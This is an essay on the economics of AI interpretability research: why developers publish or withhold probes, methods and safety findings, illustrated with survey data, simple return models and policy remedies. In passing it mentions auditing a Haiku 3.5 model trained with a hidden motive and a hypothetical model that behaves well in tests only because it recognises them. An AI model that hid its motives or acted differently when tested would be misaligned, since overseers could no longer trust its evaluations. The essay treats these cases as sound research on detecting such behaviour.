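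Steering is the third example. In 2023, Turner and colleagues steered an open GPT-2 model using the difference between its activations on two prompts, and others soon did the same in Llama. Anthropic's auditors later used this kind of difference to change how strongly Opus 4.6 represented being tested. They compared its activations on a prompt that said it was undergoing testing and a matched prompt that did not, then added the difference to its activations, or subtracted it, on other tests. Anthropic later used the directions from this audit to check its NLAs. Steering the model towards test awareness made the NLAs' descriptions mention tests more often on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering it the other way had the opposite effect.

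Closed developers also borrow more general techniques. Anthropic trained its NLAs for open models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights.

The exchange isn't symmetrical, though, because outsiders can try Anthropic's techniques only on open models.

### Absorptive capacity

Published research is free, but a company benefits from it only if someone there notices it, understands it and makes it work. In papers published in 1989 and 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called a firm's ability to do this its absorptive capacity, and argued that it depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. Firms acquire much of that knowledge by doing research, so research both produces new results and makes a firm better at learning from other people's results.

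Cohen and Levinthal expressed the idea in a simple model. The knowledge that firm i gains is

z_i = M_i + γ_i (θ · ΣM_j + T)

M_i is the firm's own research, and ΣM_j is its competitors' research. θ is the fraction of the competitors' research that leaks out or is published, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. The firm gains only a fraction γ_i of the knowledge available from both sources. This fraction is its absorptive capacity, which grows with its own research.

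Suppose competitors do 100 units of research, half of it becomes public, and universities add another 50 units. Anyone can then use 100 units of outside knowledge. A firm that does 10 units of research itself and can absorb 60% of the outside knowledge gains 70 units. A firm that does one unit and can absorb 10% gains 11. Of the 59-unit difference between them, 50 units come from what they learned from others.

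Absorptive capacity matters more when outside knowledge is hard to learn. The J-lens is easy enough that one person could apply it to Gemma within a week. NLAs are harder, partly because they can miss what researchers are looking for if fitted to the wrong layer. In the version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, NLAs fitted just before the middle of the model described the motive, while NLAs fitted two thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the behaviours it caused. The verbaliser is also sensitive to how strongly researchers insert an activation into it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend a strength near the 75th percentile of activation lengths, but advise trying a learned adjustment instead.

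When a developer publishes such details, others need less expertise to use its method, but they still need expertise to judge when to believe the results. Nanda expects the J-lens to have many false positives, and the output of NLAs can include made-up quotations. A company without interpretability researchers could download either tool, see "fraud" in a list of words and have little idea what to do about it. Google DeepMind has people who can reproduce the method on an open model, notice where the results differ from Claude's and judge whether the method is worth applying to Gemini.

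A firm can also acquire absorptive capacity by bringing people in. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the original version of NLAs while in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The NLA paper credits several people at other organisations with helpful conversations, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of two people who proposed a similar design in 2023. Anthropic could recognise the idea's value and try it on a frontier model because it already had a team working on the subject.

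Published interpretability research benefits some readers more than others. Competitors with their own models and researchers are best placed to benefit, because they can use a new method on the systems they sell.

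## Can a developer keep such knowledge secret?

A developer that doesn't want to help its competitors can choose not to publish, but knowledge also spreads in other ways. Economists have surveyed firms about these for decades. The surveys cover American manufacturers, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, so they show how well firms usually keep commercial secrets, but applying them to AI takes some guesswork. The evidence on AI developers themselves is mainly accounts by a few current and former employees.

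### How firms protect what they know

A firm can profit from an invention that others could copy by keeping it secret, patenting it, or relying on lead time, the period before competitors catch up. It can also rely on complementary assets, the other things it needs to make money from the invention, such as factories, a sales force or a trusted brand. Teece (1986) argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of these assets instead of the inventor. How easy imitation is depends largely on what *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* calls the appropriability regime, chiefly the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it.

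Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business how well each means of protection worked in their industry. Economists know this as the Yale survey. The scale ran from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), and these are the average answers:

| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
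|---|---|---|
| **Patents, to prevent copying** | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| **Patents, to earn royalties** | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| **Secrecy** | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| **Lead time** | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| **Gaining experience quickly** | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| **Sales or service efforts** | 4.55 | 5.59 |

The executives rated patents poorly, especially for processes, and said this was mainly because competitors could legally "invent around" them. Secrecy worked better for processes than for products, probably because a firm can hide how it makes something but has to show customers what it sells. Among the 18 industries with the most responses, drugs was the only one in which most respondents rated product patents above every other means of protection. A molecule is easy to identify, so a drug company can show that a competitor has copied it.

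Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial research laboratories in 1994 and published the results in 2000. In this Carnegie Mellon survey, too, firms in most industries relied least on patents and most on secrecy and lead time. They also seemed to use secrecy to protect products much more than firms had in the Yale survey.

These are opinions on a scale with no fixed meaning, and executives in the same industry often disagreed. The Yale survey also left out firms without publicly traded securities. That excluded most start-ups, and a patent may be the most marketable thing a start-up owns.

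Most interpretability work is more like a process than a product. For example, a probe that screens conversations runs on the developer's servers, and customers see only that the model refused to answer, so secrecy should protect the probe better than it protects a chatbot's visible features.

A patent would probably do little to stop competitors from using the knowledge. Azoulay and colleagues point out that much AI research may count as an abstract concept, which can't be patented, and that the field moves faster than patent examiners do. In 2017, Google published a preprint describing the broad design of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Its competitors then built their own models on it. A patent would also be hard to enforce, because a competitor would run a patented probe on its own machines, where the patent holder couldn't see it.

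### How long secrets last

In 1985, the economist Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how fast technological information reached their rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

A competitor can know how a product works and still be unable to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its competitors lacked.

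The Yale survey gives similar figures. In 74 of 129 lines of business, the median respondent estimated that a competitor would need a year or less to duplicate a typical unpatented process. The most common estimate of the cost of duplication was 51% to 75% of what the innovator had spent on research and development.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace how ideas spread and found longer lags. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has used an idea and written about it, so rivals could still have heard about a discovery within a year.

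Mansfield's imitation costs include factories and marketing, which a company copying an interpretability method mostly doesn't need. A company that already has a model and the computers to run it can copy the J-lens with ten prompts and someone who understands gradients. Mansfield's figures on know-how are a better guide to methods such as the natural language autoencoder, where the choice of layer and other settings can determine whether the tool finds anything. Azoulay and colleagues compare AI to recombinant DNA, a technique that for years spread only as fast as its pioneers could train newcomers, in something like a long apprenticeship, even though its scientific basis seemed open to everyone.

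A finding is harder to protect because competitors can discover it themselves. The executives in the Yale survey rated independent research the most effective way to learn about a rival's technology, at 4.76 for processes and 5.00 for products, compared with 4.07 and 4.83 for reverse engineering. OpenAI's findings on emergent misalignment are an example, since outside researchers reached a related result in Qwen the same month.

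None of these figures applies well to an artifact such as a probe. A developer can keep a probe secret for as long as it keeps its servers secure, and by the time anyone obtained the probe, the model it was built for might be out of service.

### What employees take with them

Arrow noted in 1962 that employees carry information with them when they change jobs. In the Yale survey, executives rated ways to learn about a rival's technology. On average, they gave hiring the rival's research staff about 4 out of 7 and conversations with its employees 3.64. Scores differed widely between industries. Levin and colleagues sorted the industries into groups, including one of 43 industries in which such personal channels were the most important way to learn about new processes. In that group, hiring scored 5.1 and conversations 4.8. The grouping fitted the data loosely, so it is only a rough guide.

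von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, explains why engineers talk to their competitors' engineers. Much of the know-how they need is too specialised to appear in any publication. An engineer can spend time and money working it out or ask someone who knows, and the person who knows often works for a firm that makes a similar product.

Interpretability researchers are in much the same position. Their field is small, and several of the employers that can offer them access to a frontier model are in the San Francisco area. But there is little evidence that secrets pass between AI companies this way. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on conversations with current and former employees of AI companies. It quotes one former member of OpenAI's technical staff, whose impression was that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". The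 author adds that such talk may help companies located near each other but probably doesn't reach more distant developers, such as those in China.

A researcher who leaves Anthropic for Google could remember a finding, such as that a certain kind of deception shows up in the middle layers. She would also remember most of a method, including settings that didn't work and ideas that failed after six months of work, which published papers seldom mention. She couldn't remember a probe with thousands of entries, and a probe built for Claude wouldn't work on Gemini anyway.

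The developer can have an employee sign a non-disclosure agreement, but if she leaves, it would struggle to prove that she chose an experiment because of something she learned in her last job. It also can't easily stop her from joining a competitor, because California generally doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. Azoulay and colleagues expect movement between firms to spread more of this knowledge as people with AI skills become less scarce.

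### The weights as a complementary asset

In Teece's terms, a model's weights are a complementary asset to knowledge about the model. Someone who knows how to monitor a chatbot cheaply still needs a chatbot that people use. Azoulay and colleagues distinguish generic assets, which firms can readily obtain, from specialised assets, which have few substitutes. Weights can be generic or specialised, depending on the knowledge they complement.

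A probe fitted to Claude works only with Claude's weights, which makes them an extremely specialised asset. As long as Anthropic controls the weights, it can be fairly relaxed about who sees the probe, unless an attacker could use it to find inputs that the probe misses.

A published method can be used on any good model. If Anthropic publishes a cheaper way to detect misuse, Google can use it on Gemini and OpenAI can use it on GPT, even if Claude's weights stay secret. Keeping the weights secret does stop customers and small start-ups from using the method on Claude, so it mainly protects Anthropic from the parties that compete with it least.

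The value of a method also depends on what else a company has. Azoulay and colleagues list three complementary assets: computing hardware, the infrastructure for serving a model to customers, and the expertise in AI safety that companies build up as they develop models. For example, a probe that cuts the cost of screening saves more money for a company with more traffic. A large developer could therefore gain more from a rival's published method than the rival did.

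Closed weights protect knowledge of a model's internals only as long as they don't leak. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. If Claude's weights leaked, anyone with enough computing power could fit new probes to them, so Anthropic would gain very little by keeping its own probes secret.

### What AI developers are said to withhold

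*On closed-door AI safety research* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They had to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and persuade several colleagues before any release. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of papers that could help competitors or make Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals.

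The report concerns AI research in general, and the people who described the policy's effects had left Google DeepMind. It doesn't show how often the company has held back interpretability work. In 2026, the company published a detailed account of the probes that guard Gemini, including their error rates, and Neel Nanda publicly discussed his replication of Anthropic's J-lens. So the policy, if it is still in force, allows researchers to share some commercially useful results.

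People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety work it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, who had recently left the company, wrote in July 2025 that most of it goes unpublished. He was thinking mostly of work on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI publishes most of its work relevant to existential risk, though he acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said getting approval had become harder over the years, particularly for a paper that described a problem without a solution.

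A prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, but that it didn't publish everything. A lead researcher said much the same more recently, adding that teams weigh how useful a result would be to others against the work of writing it up.

All of this evidence is anecdotal. It comes from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, whom the author could reach or whose posts the author had read. Hardly any of it is specifically about interpretability. It is fairly strong evidence that developers keep some safety research to themselves, since people at different companies say so independently, but we can't tell from it how much they withhold or why.

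Many of the possible reasons for not publishing are innocent. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and a lot of useful engineering is too dull to publish. The essay also suggests strategic reasons, which it calls "safety hoarding". A company might want to be known as the only safe developer, or to be ready before its competitors when regulation tightens. It might also withhold a safety technique it considers too expensive to use, because people would ask why it wasn't using it. The author thinks the innocent reasons probably explain most of what goes unpublished today, and I see nothing in the accounts to contradict that.

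In 2026, Anthropic published the J-lens and its natural language autoencoders with code, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of withholding such knowledge. But these releases don't settle the matter, because published papers can't show what a company left out.

### Safety knowledge in autonomous vehicles

Makers of self-driving cars face a similar choice. The same essay describes a study by Sandhaus and colleagues (April 2025), who interviewed people in the industry about why companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private and as a competitive edge for their companies. One called data "the new gold" because whoever develops the solutions first gets to market first.

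Interviewees worried that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how its machine-learning models work. An AI developer might similarly worry that raw activations reveal a model's width. Interviewees also complained that many companies were wasting effort by sending cars around the San Francisco Bay Area to record the same streets. Closed interpretability research could lead to duplication like this, because outside researchers have to guess which questions the companies have already answered.

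The comparison fails in other respects. According to the essay, a company has to demonstrate that its self-driving cars are safe before it can deploy them, and customers already understand why they wouldn't want an unsafe car. Safety knowledge therefore helps determine which companies can sell their cars. AI developers in most places can release a language model without a comparable demonstration, so knowledge of its internals gives them less of an advantage over competitors. That could change if the law required such a demonstration.

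Crash data is also harder to reproduce than many interpretability findings. It comes from a company's own cars on real roads, and a competitor can't recreate a rare accident at will, so a car company that withholds its data may keep an advantage for years. Anyone with the skill and the computers can recreate many interpretability findings in an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, so an AI developer that withholds a general finding can lose its advantage if someone else looks for it there.

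Sandhaus and colleagues propose that policymakers separate safety-essential knowledge, which companies should share, from design insights, which they may keep secret. For interpretability, such a rule might require a developer to publish its methods and general findings but let it keep its artifacts secret. The rule would be hard to apply to findings that matter for safety and also help a competitor build a better model.

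### Secrecy for the sake of safety

Some people who want AI to develop more safely also argue for secrecy. They reason that someone who understands why a model works can more easily improve it. For example, an interpretability researcher who finds that half of a layer does nothing useful has also found a way to make the model cheaper to run. If such discoveries speed up the development of dangerous AI more than they help control it, publishing them does harm.

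People who hold this view can still support interpretability. They may think today's research is too far from such discoveries to be worth hiding, and that secrecy would stunt a young field. But they expect the danger to grow as the field succeeds, because research good enough to make powerful AI safe would probably also reveal ways to make it more powerful. They think researchers should be ready to stop publishing before that happens.

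Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, is a much-discussed precedent. Researchers developed it to make models follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money for more capable models. People still disagree about whether it did more good than harm, and researchers could hardly have settled the question before publishing.

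The main objection is that secrecy would slow the improvement of interpretability tools. If progress depends on a few great insights, a closed group might achieve them, but it will end up with worse tools if progress depends on software that thousands of people use, complain about and gradually fix. The deep-learning library PyTorch improved this way. Levin and colleagues similarly suggest that the semiconductor industry's rapid progress in the 1950s and 1960s, when each advance built on earlier ones, might have been impossible if the law had strongly protected each invention.

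Suppose that open tools made more capable AI arrive six months sooner over five years, but also let every developer easily examine its own models. Someone who sees interpretability as a set of tools might accept that tradeoff, while someone who expects a few dangerous insights might not. At least for now, I find the case for openness stronger for methods than for specific findings about how to make a model learn faster, because the J-lens and natural language autoencoders improved quickly once outsiders could test them, and neither has an obvious use in making models more capable.

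A developer that withholds a dual-use result in the name of caution may also have a commercial motive. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the company may still use the result in its own next model. That would speed up AI development anyway and give the company an advantage over its competitors. Outsiders would find its reasons for secrecy more convincing if it also committed to not using the result.

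As a compromise between publishing and secrecy, researchers could share results within a network whose members promise not to use them to build more capable models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, already offers a channel between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through it in March 2025 to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. From what the Forum has made public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover techniques for dealing with these problems, and it is unclear how binding it is. Such a network would also exclude most academics, and each new member would add to the risk that someone changes jobs and takes the knowledge with them.

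## Does exclusive access give developers enough reason to invest?

Nelson and Arrow argued that firms do too little research because others share the benefits. Exclusive access to a model's internals solves this problem for some projects, because a developer that can keep what it learns to itself has more reason to pay for the research. But a developer may also turn down research because most of the benefit would go to the public, and excluding competitors doesn't change that.

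### A simple calculation

Suppose a developer is considering a research project that would cost c and be worth v to it, in lower computing bills or extra sales. The knowledge leaks with probability p. If it leaks, a share t of it is useful to n competitors, and each would gain x and take business b from the developer if all of it were useful. Third parties, who are neither customers nor competitors, gain e, mainly by avoiding harm. Then:

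private return = v − c − ptnb

social return = v − c + ptnx + e

The second line leaves out lost business because competitors gain what the developer loses, and x includes only competitors' other gains. A developer interested only in profit funds a project if its private return is above zero, but society benefits from any project whose social return is above zero.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate three kinds of project, with four competitors (n = 4) and b = 0.5. The units could be millions of dollars.

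| | Probe for one model | General method | Safety finding about one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost (c)** | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| **Value to the developer (v)** | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| **Chance of a leak (p)** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **Share useful to competitors (t)** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Gain to each competitor (x)** | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **Gain to third parties (e)** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Private return** | 2.9 | −3.44 | −2.02 |
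| **Social return** | 3.6 | 12.4 | 8.16 |

The developer builds the probe and captures most of its value, so exclusive access works well here.

The developer doesn't invest in the general method, although society would gain 12.4 from it. The expected leakage, ptn, is 0.8 × 0.9 × 4 = 2.88, so competitors would gain 14.4 on average and take 1.44 in business from the developer. Perfect secrecy would prevent that 1.44 loss, but the developer would still lose 2 on the project. Secrecy changes the decision only when leaks would turn a small profit into a loss. If the method were worth 11 to the developer instead of 8, the private return would be −0.44 with leaks and 1 with perfect secrecy. Secrecy would then get the method developed, but society would gain only 1, compared with 15.4 if the developer went ahead despite the leaks.

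The safety finding could be that a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises them. The developer turns the project down because the work costs 6 and the developer would gain only 4. Third parties would gain 10, but the developer would receive none of that, and excluding rivals does not make it bear the harm to others. Leaks hardly matter, since they cost the developer just 0.02 on average.

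### Spillovers and business stealing

The calculation leaves out that developers also do research to take business from competitors. A developer that improves its chatbot may win customers who would otherwise pay someone else. The developer counts all of that revenue as a return, but much of it is a loss to its competitors. Economists call this business stealing, and if it outweighs spillovers, firms do too much research.

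In 2013, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen published a way to separate spillovers from business stealing. They used cosine similarity to compare firms by the kinds of technology they patent and, separately, by the markets they sell in. If a firm benefits when others with similar patents do more research, that suggests a spillover, while a loss when firms in similar markets do more research suggests business stealing.

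Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, applied the method to 1,985 listed American firms, with most of the data running to 2015. They calculated the returns to an extra dollar of research and development as

private return = (Y/G)(ψ₁ − ½γ)

social return = (Y/G)(ψ₁ + ψ₂)

Y/G is the ratio of a firm's sales to its accumulated research, 2.345 for the median firm. ψ₁ measures how much a firm's own research raises its output (0.015), and ψ₂ measures how much research by technologically similar firms raises it (0.231). γ measures how research by product competitors affects a firm's market value (−0.086). The ½ reflects an assumption that half of this loss in market value comes from lower output and half from lower prices.

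The private return is 13.6% and the social return is 57.7%. Only about 3.5 percentage points of the private return come from the firm's own higher productivity, and the other 10 come from taking business from competitors. Taking business is therefore a large part of why firms do research, but the benefit to other firms is much larger, at about 54 points. The 2013 study found a private return of 20.7% and a social return of 55.0%.

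These figures assume that all firms are the same size and equally connected, and that the measured relationships are causal. Lucking and colleagues checked causality using differences in research tax credits. The effect of similar firms' research on productivity held up, but its effect on market value fell by about two thirds.

The four-to-one ratio is an average over all kinds of research, mostly by manufacturers, and may be too high for AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use similar technology and sell to similar customers, so the firms that learn most from a developer's research are often the ones that can take its business. The 2013 study found the strongest business stealing in pharmaceuticals, where companies make "me-too" drugs that resemble a competitor's. The chatbot market may be more like pharmaceuticals than like most manufacturing. But academics and people who build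 on open-weight models can benefit from interpretability research without competing with the developer that paid for it.

### What a firm loses when rivals use its research

*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) studies the cost that b represents in the calculation. It finds that firms do more research when they use it themselves and less when rivals use it.

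In a 2020 draft, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied 3,807 listed American firms and about 800,000 scientific papers from 1980 to 2015. To see who used a firm's research, they counted the patents that cited its papers, giving more weight to citations from firms that sold similar products.

A firm's papers added more to its market value when its own patents cited them and less when its rivals' patents did. An estimated 0.63 of an internal citation offsets the damage from one rival citation. Citations by rivals grew faster than internal ones over the period studied. By a rough calculation, these changes could explain up to 40% of the fall in corporate publications.

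Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto illustrates both effects. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com profited from discoveries that Xerox failed to turn into products. But the centre also gave Xerox the laser printer, which was close to its main business and, at least for a time, earned back what Xerox had invested in the centre. Probes that screen conversations are similarly close to an AI developer's main business, while a general account of how models hold intermediate results is further from it and easier for others to use.

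The incentive to invest also depends on how quickly others can imitate a discovery. Arora and colleagues quote a former Bell Labs researcher who compared photocopying with high-temperature superconductivity. Xerox had years to patent photocopying techniques while other institutions showed little interest. When IBM scientists announced high-temperature superconductivity in the 1980s, other laboratories made important further discoveries within weeks. The J-lens spread more like superconductivity, since a Google DeepMind researcher had replicated it by the day Anthropic published it.

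The study isn't presented as proof of cause and effect. It also measures research by counting papers, so a firm that kept doing research but stopped publishing it would look much like one that had stopped the research. Some of the apparent drop in investment could be concealment. Outsiders lack the knowledge in either case, but if the research wasn't done, the firm lacks it too.

### Harm to people outside the market

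The social return of the safety finding depends almost entirely on e. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains why companies tend to neglect such benefits. They have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread over many people, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the potential harm from AI would fall on third parties. If a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital may not be the developer's customer and may not find out which model the attacker used.

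Competition can make this worse. A developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, so a safety finding can cost it sales as well as the researchers' salaries.

Another problem, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), is that companies have to pay for exploratory safety research up front. Inventing a method costs the same whether it protects one model or fifty, and a competitor that gets it for free has no such cost to recover. The paper says this gives strong reason to suspect that the market supplies too little of this research. It also says that nobody knows how much of the safety work AI will need is exploratory and how much consists of small improvements, which are easier for a company to profit from.

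Most of this is inference from economic theory and other industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a newer theoretical paper, suggests that the shortfall depends on a company's place in the supply chain. It analyses a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing companies build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model provider may invest too little, both for the industry's profits and for the welfare of the market as a whole, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

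If that is right, exclusive access reserves interpretability research for developers even though much of the benefit goes to others. A bank that uses Claude to advise its customers might gladly pay for a probe that warned of false statements, but it would have to ask Anthropic to build one. Anthropic could capture some of the value by charging for this service. But it would be difficult to charge each customer what the research is worth to them, and many of the people the probe protected would be neither Anthropic's customers nor the bank's.

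### Duplicated work and missing checks

When developers keep their research secret, the industry may pay for the same work several times. Suppose five developers each spend 10 on a method worth 12 to each of them. Each gains 2, for a combined gain of 10. If one developed the method and the other four copied it for 2 each, the combined gain would be 42. The industry's total spending on interpretability is therefore a poor guide to how much it learns.

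Some repetition is useful because it exposes mistakes, but only if people compare the results. Two companies that secretly run the same experiment and get different answers will each believe their own result. Open research on model internals has needed a lot of correction. Later studies narrowed the claim about truth directions, and random vectors turned out to have much of the effect of Syed's transferred vectors. A developer's own staff can look for such errors, but they may share the assumptions that caused them.

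A developer loses money if it acts on a false finding. Suppose acting on a finding gains the developer 4 if it is true and loses it 3 if it is false. If the finding has a 70% chance of being true, acting on it is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 on average. If it survived testing by outside researchers and the developer became 90% confident in it, that value would rise to 3.3. If it failed, the developer would avoid the loss of 3. The developer itself gets this benefit, so even a selfish developer has some reason to let others test its claims.

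### The help that a closed developer forgoes

Outsiders can also improve a model if they can modify and study it. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) examines why companies give away models that are very expensive to train. In this theory, a company first chooses how open to make its model, and then other developers choose which model to build on. Openness attracts more developers, and the company learns from their applications and fine-tuned versions when it builds its next model, which attracts still more developers.

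Using data from Hugging Face and the models' documentation, Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They conclude that companies must expect later improvements to make up the rest. The reasoning is partly circular, because they set the costs of openness so that the companies' actual choices look sensible, and then infer how large the long-term benefits would have to be. The companies might have misjudged. The figures are also preliminary and concern open models as a whole, so they don't show how much interpretability contributes.

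The result still suggests that closure has a drawback the simple calculation leaves out, which is that the developer misses improvements outsiders would make. Publishing the general method would make a leak certain and lower the developer's private return from −3.44 to −3.8, but the return would be positive if outsiders' improvements were worth more than 3.8 to the developer. Anthropic may get some of this benefit from the tools it releases for open models, but it misses the discoveries outsiders would make in Claude itself, such as a flaw that no open model has.

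Jamison and Yu cite work by Habibi which finds that developers may have less incentive to release a model openly as its quality approaches the frontier. A company with one of the best models could lose more sales by releasing it, and competitors could learn more from it.

### Why developers might invest enough, or too much

Developers pay for interpretability, and according to Amodei, Anthropic did so for years before the work had any commercial value. This fits the calculation only if v includes more than savings and sales.

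Publishing research can also improve a developer's reputation. Arora and colleagues list several reasons economists have given for corporate science, including attracting talented scientists and impressing investors, customers and regulators. An AI company that publishes striking research on its model's internals may find it easier to hire, and a government may trust it more. The publicity is worth more if others build on the work. But citations by rivals lowered firms' market value on average, which suggests that the gain in reputation doesn't usually outweigh the loss to rivals. AI could be an exception, because talented researchers are scarce and safety is part of how Anthropic in particular presents itself.

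The law can also make developers pay for harm to others. If victims could sue, the developer would count part of e as its own gain. If regulators required a company to show how a model's good behaviour comes about before releasing it, the safety finding would be worth as much as the sales that depended on the release. For a leading model, those sales would be worth far more than the finding cost to produce.

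Rivalry can increase spending further. Lucking and colleagues found that firms tended to spend more on research when their product competitors did, and that this tendency strengthened over time. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. Developers could compete over interpretability in the same way, each adding researchers to avoid looking less careful than the others.

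Developers could also invest too much. Suppose an interpretability project costs 5 and brings in 7, but 4 of the 7 comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor. The developer makes a profit of 2, but society loses 2 because it gains only 3 from a project that cost 5. Research that reveals how to make a dangerous model more capable could also be profitable for the developer but harmful to society, because e would be negative.

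Developers are most likely to overinvest in work that impresses people or improves the product. A picture of a model's hidden "thoughts" attracts more attention than a careful count of how often the same words appear when nothing is wrong. A developer could therefore spend too much on demonstrations and too little on checking them, even if its total spending looked adequate.

There is no good estimate of how large these effects are in AI. Developers seem most likely to underinvest in general methods that don't save them much money and in safety findings that mostly protect the public. The case that they underinvest in probes and other tools that cut costs is weak, since they already have good commercial reasons to build them.

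### Comparing remedies

**Public funding** can pay for research that benefits many developers. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy something if a company develops it. It also proposes research agreements between companies and federal agencies, and a preference for more interpretable systems when the government buys AI for high-stakes uses. Tax credits lower c, and the purchasing preference raises v.

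In the simple calculation, a 35% tax credit would be just enough to get the developer to invest in two projects it would otherwise reject. The method would cost the developer 6.5 instead of 10, raising its private return to 0.06. The safety finding would cost 3.9 instead of 6, raising its private return to 0.08. The government would pay 5.6 for these two projects, and society would gain 20.56. The government would also pay 0.7 towards the probe, which the developer would have built anyway. The credit needed would change with the numbers, and a real government wouldn't know v.

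Officials would also have to decide what counts as interpretability, because a company might relabel ordinary product work to claim the credit. The Federation of American Scientists memo recognises that ranking companies' efforts is currently hard. It suggests developing standard measures, though it says this might be premature.

Grants to universities avoid much of this difficulty, and academics usually publish. If a university could develop the general method for the same 10 and gave it to everyone, the social return would be 16 instead of 12.4. However, *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) found that companies respond little or not at all to abstract advances in public knowledge. University inventions tended to replace companies' own and reduce their demand for internal research, but people trained at universities helped companies innovate.

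Replacing a developer's research with university research matters less if the university can do the same work and share it, but universities can't do this for research on a closed model's internals. Paying to train interpretability researchers looks more useful than paying for theory alone, because some graduates will join the developers and know how to use published research.

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm to third parties. The developer would pay for the safety finding if it had to bear just over a fifth of the harm the finding would prevent (0.202 × 10 = 2.02). Liability would not add any reason to invest in the general method, whose benefits in this example go to competitors.

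To hold a developer liable, a court has to connect the harm to a particular model, which is difficult for the kinds of harm that companies neglect most. Liability could also discourage research if a developer that had found a flaw faced heavier penalties than one that had never looked. Courts or legislators could reduce that risk by treating a failure to look for flaws as negligence.

Insurance might extend the incentive created by liability to research that also benefits other developers. An insurer that covered five developers would gain from a method that reduced claims against all five, so it might pay for work that none of them would fund alone. It would need enough access to judge the work, and the research it funded could also reduce claims for competing insurers that hadn't paid for it.

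**Access rules** let outside researchers do the work. If those researchers paid for the safety finding, the developer would gain 4 without spending 6. Even if they published everything, the developer would lose only 0.2 to competitors, plus the staff time needed to host the researchers. Developers may still refuse, because visitors could learn more valuable secrets or publish something embarrassing. Access rules also address the lack of checks better than the other remedies, but they don't fund the research. A foundation or government would have to do that, or a law would have to make the developer pay without letting it choose the results.

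| Remedy | Benefits to other developers | Harm to third parties | Duplication and missing checks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **University grants** | Pay for general methods | Help if the research can use open models | Help, because academics publish | Universities can't study closed models without access |
| **Tax credits for developers** | Can pay for general methods | Can pay for safety findings | Little effect unless developers must publish | Also pay for work developers would do anyway |
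| **Liability** | Little effect | Makes developers count some of it | Little effect | Victims have to trace the harm |
| **Access rules** | Help if outsiders can publish methods | Help if someone funds safety research | Help the most | Someone has to pay, and secrets may leak |

A rule that forced developers to publish all their interpretability research would spread existing knowledge but could reduce new research. For example, the version of the general method worth 11 to its developer has a private return of 1 under perfect secrecy, so the developer goes ahead. If the developer had to publish the method, it would lose 1.8 in business to competitors and its return would be −0.8, so it wouldn't do the research and nobody would get the method. Governments could avoid this by requiring publication only of research they had helped to pay for, with a subsidy large enough to cover the lost business.
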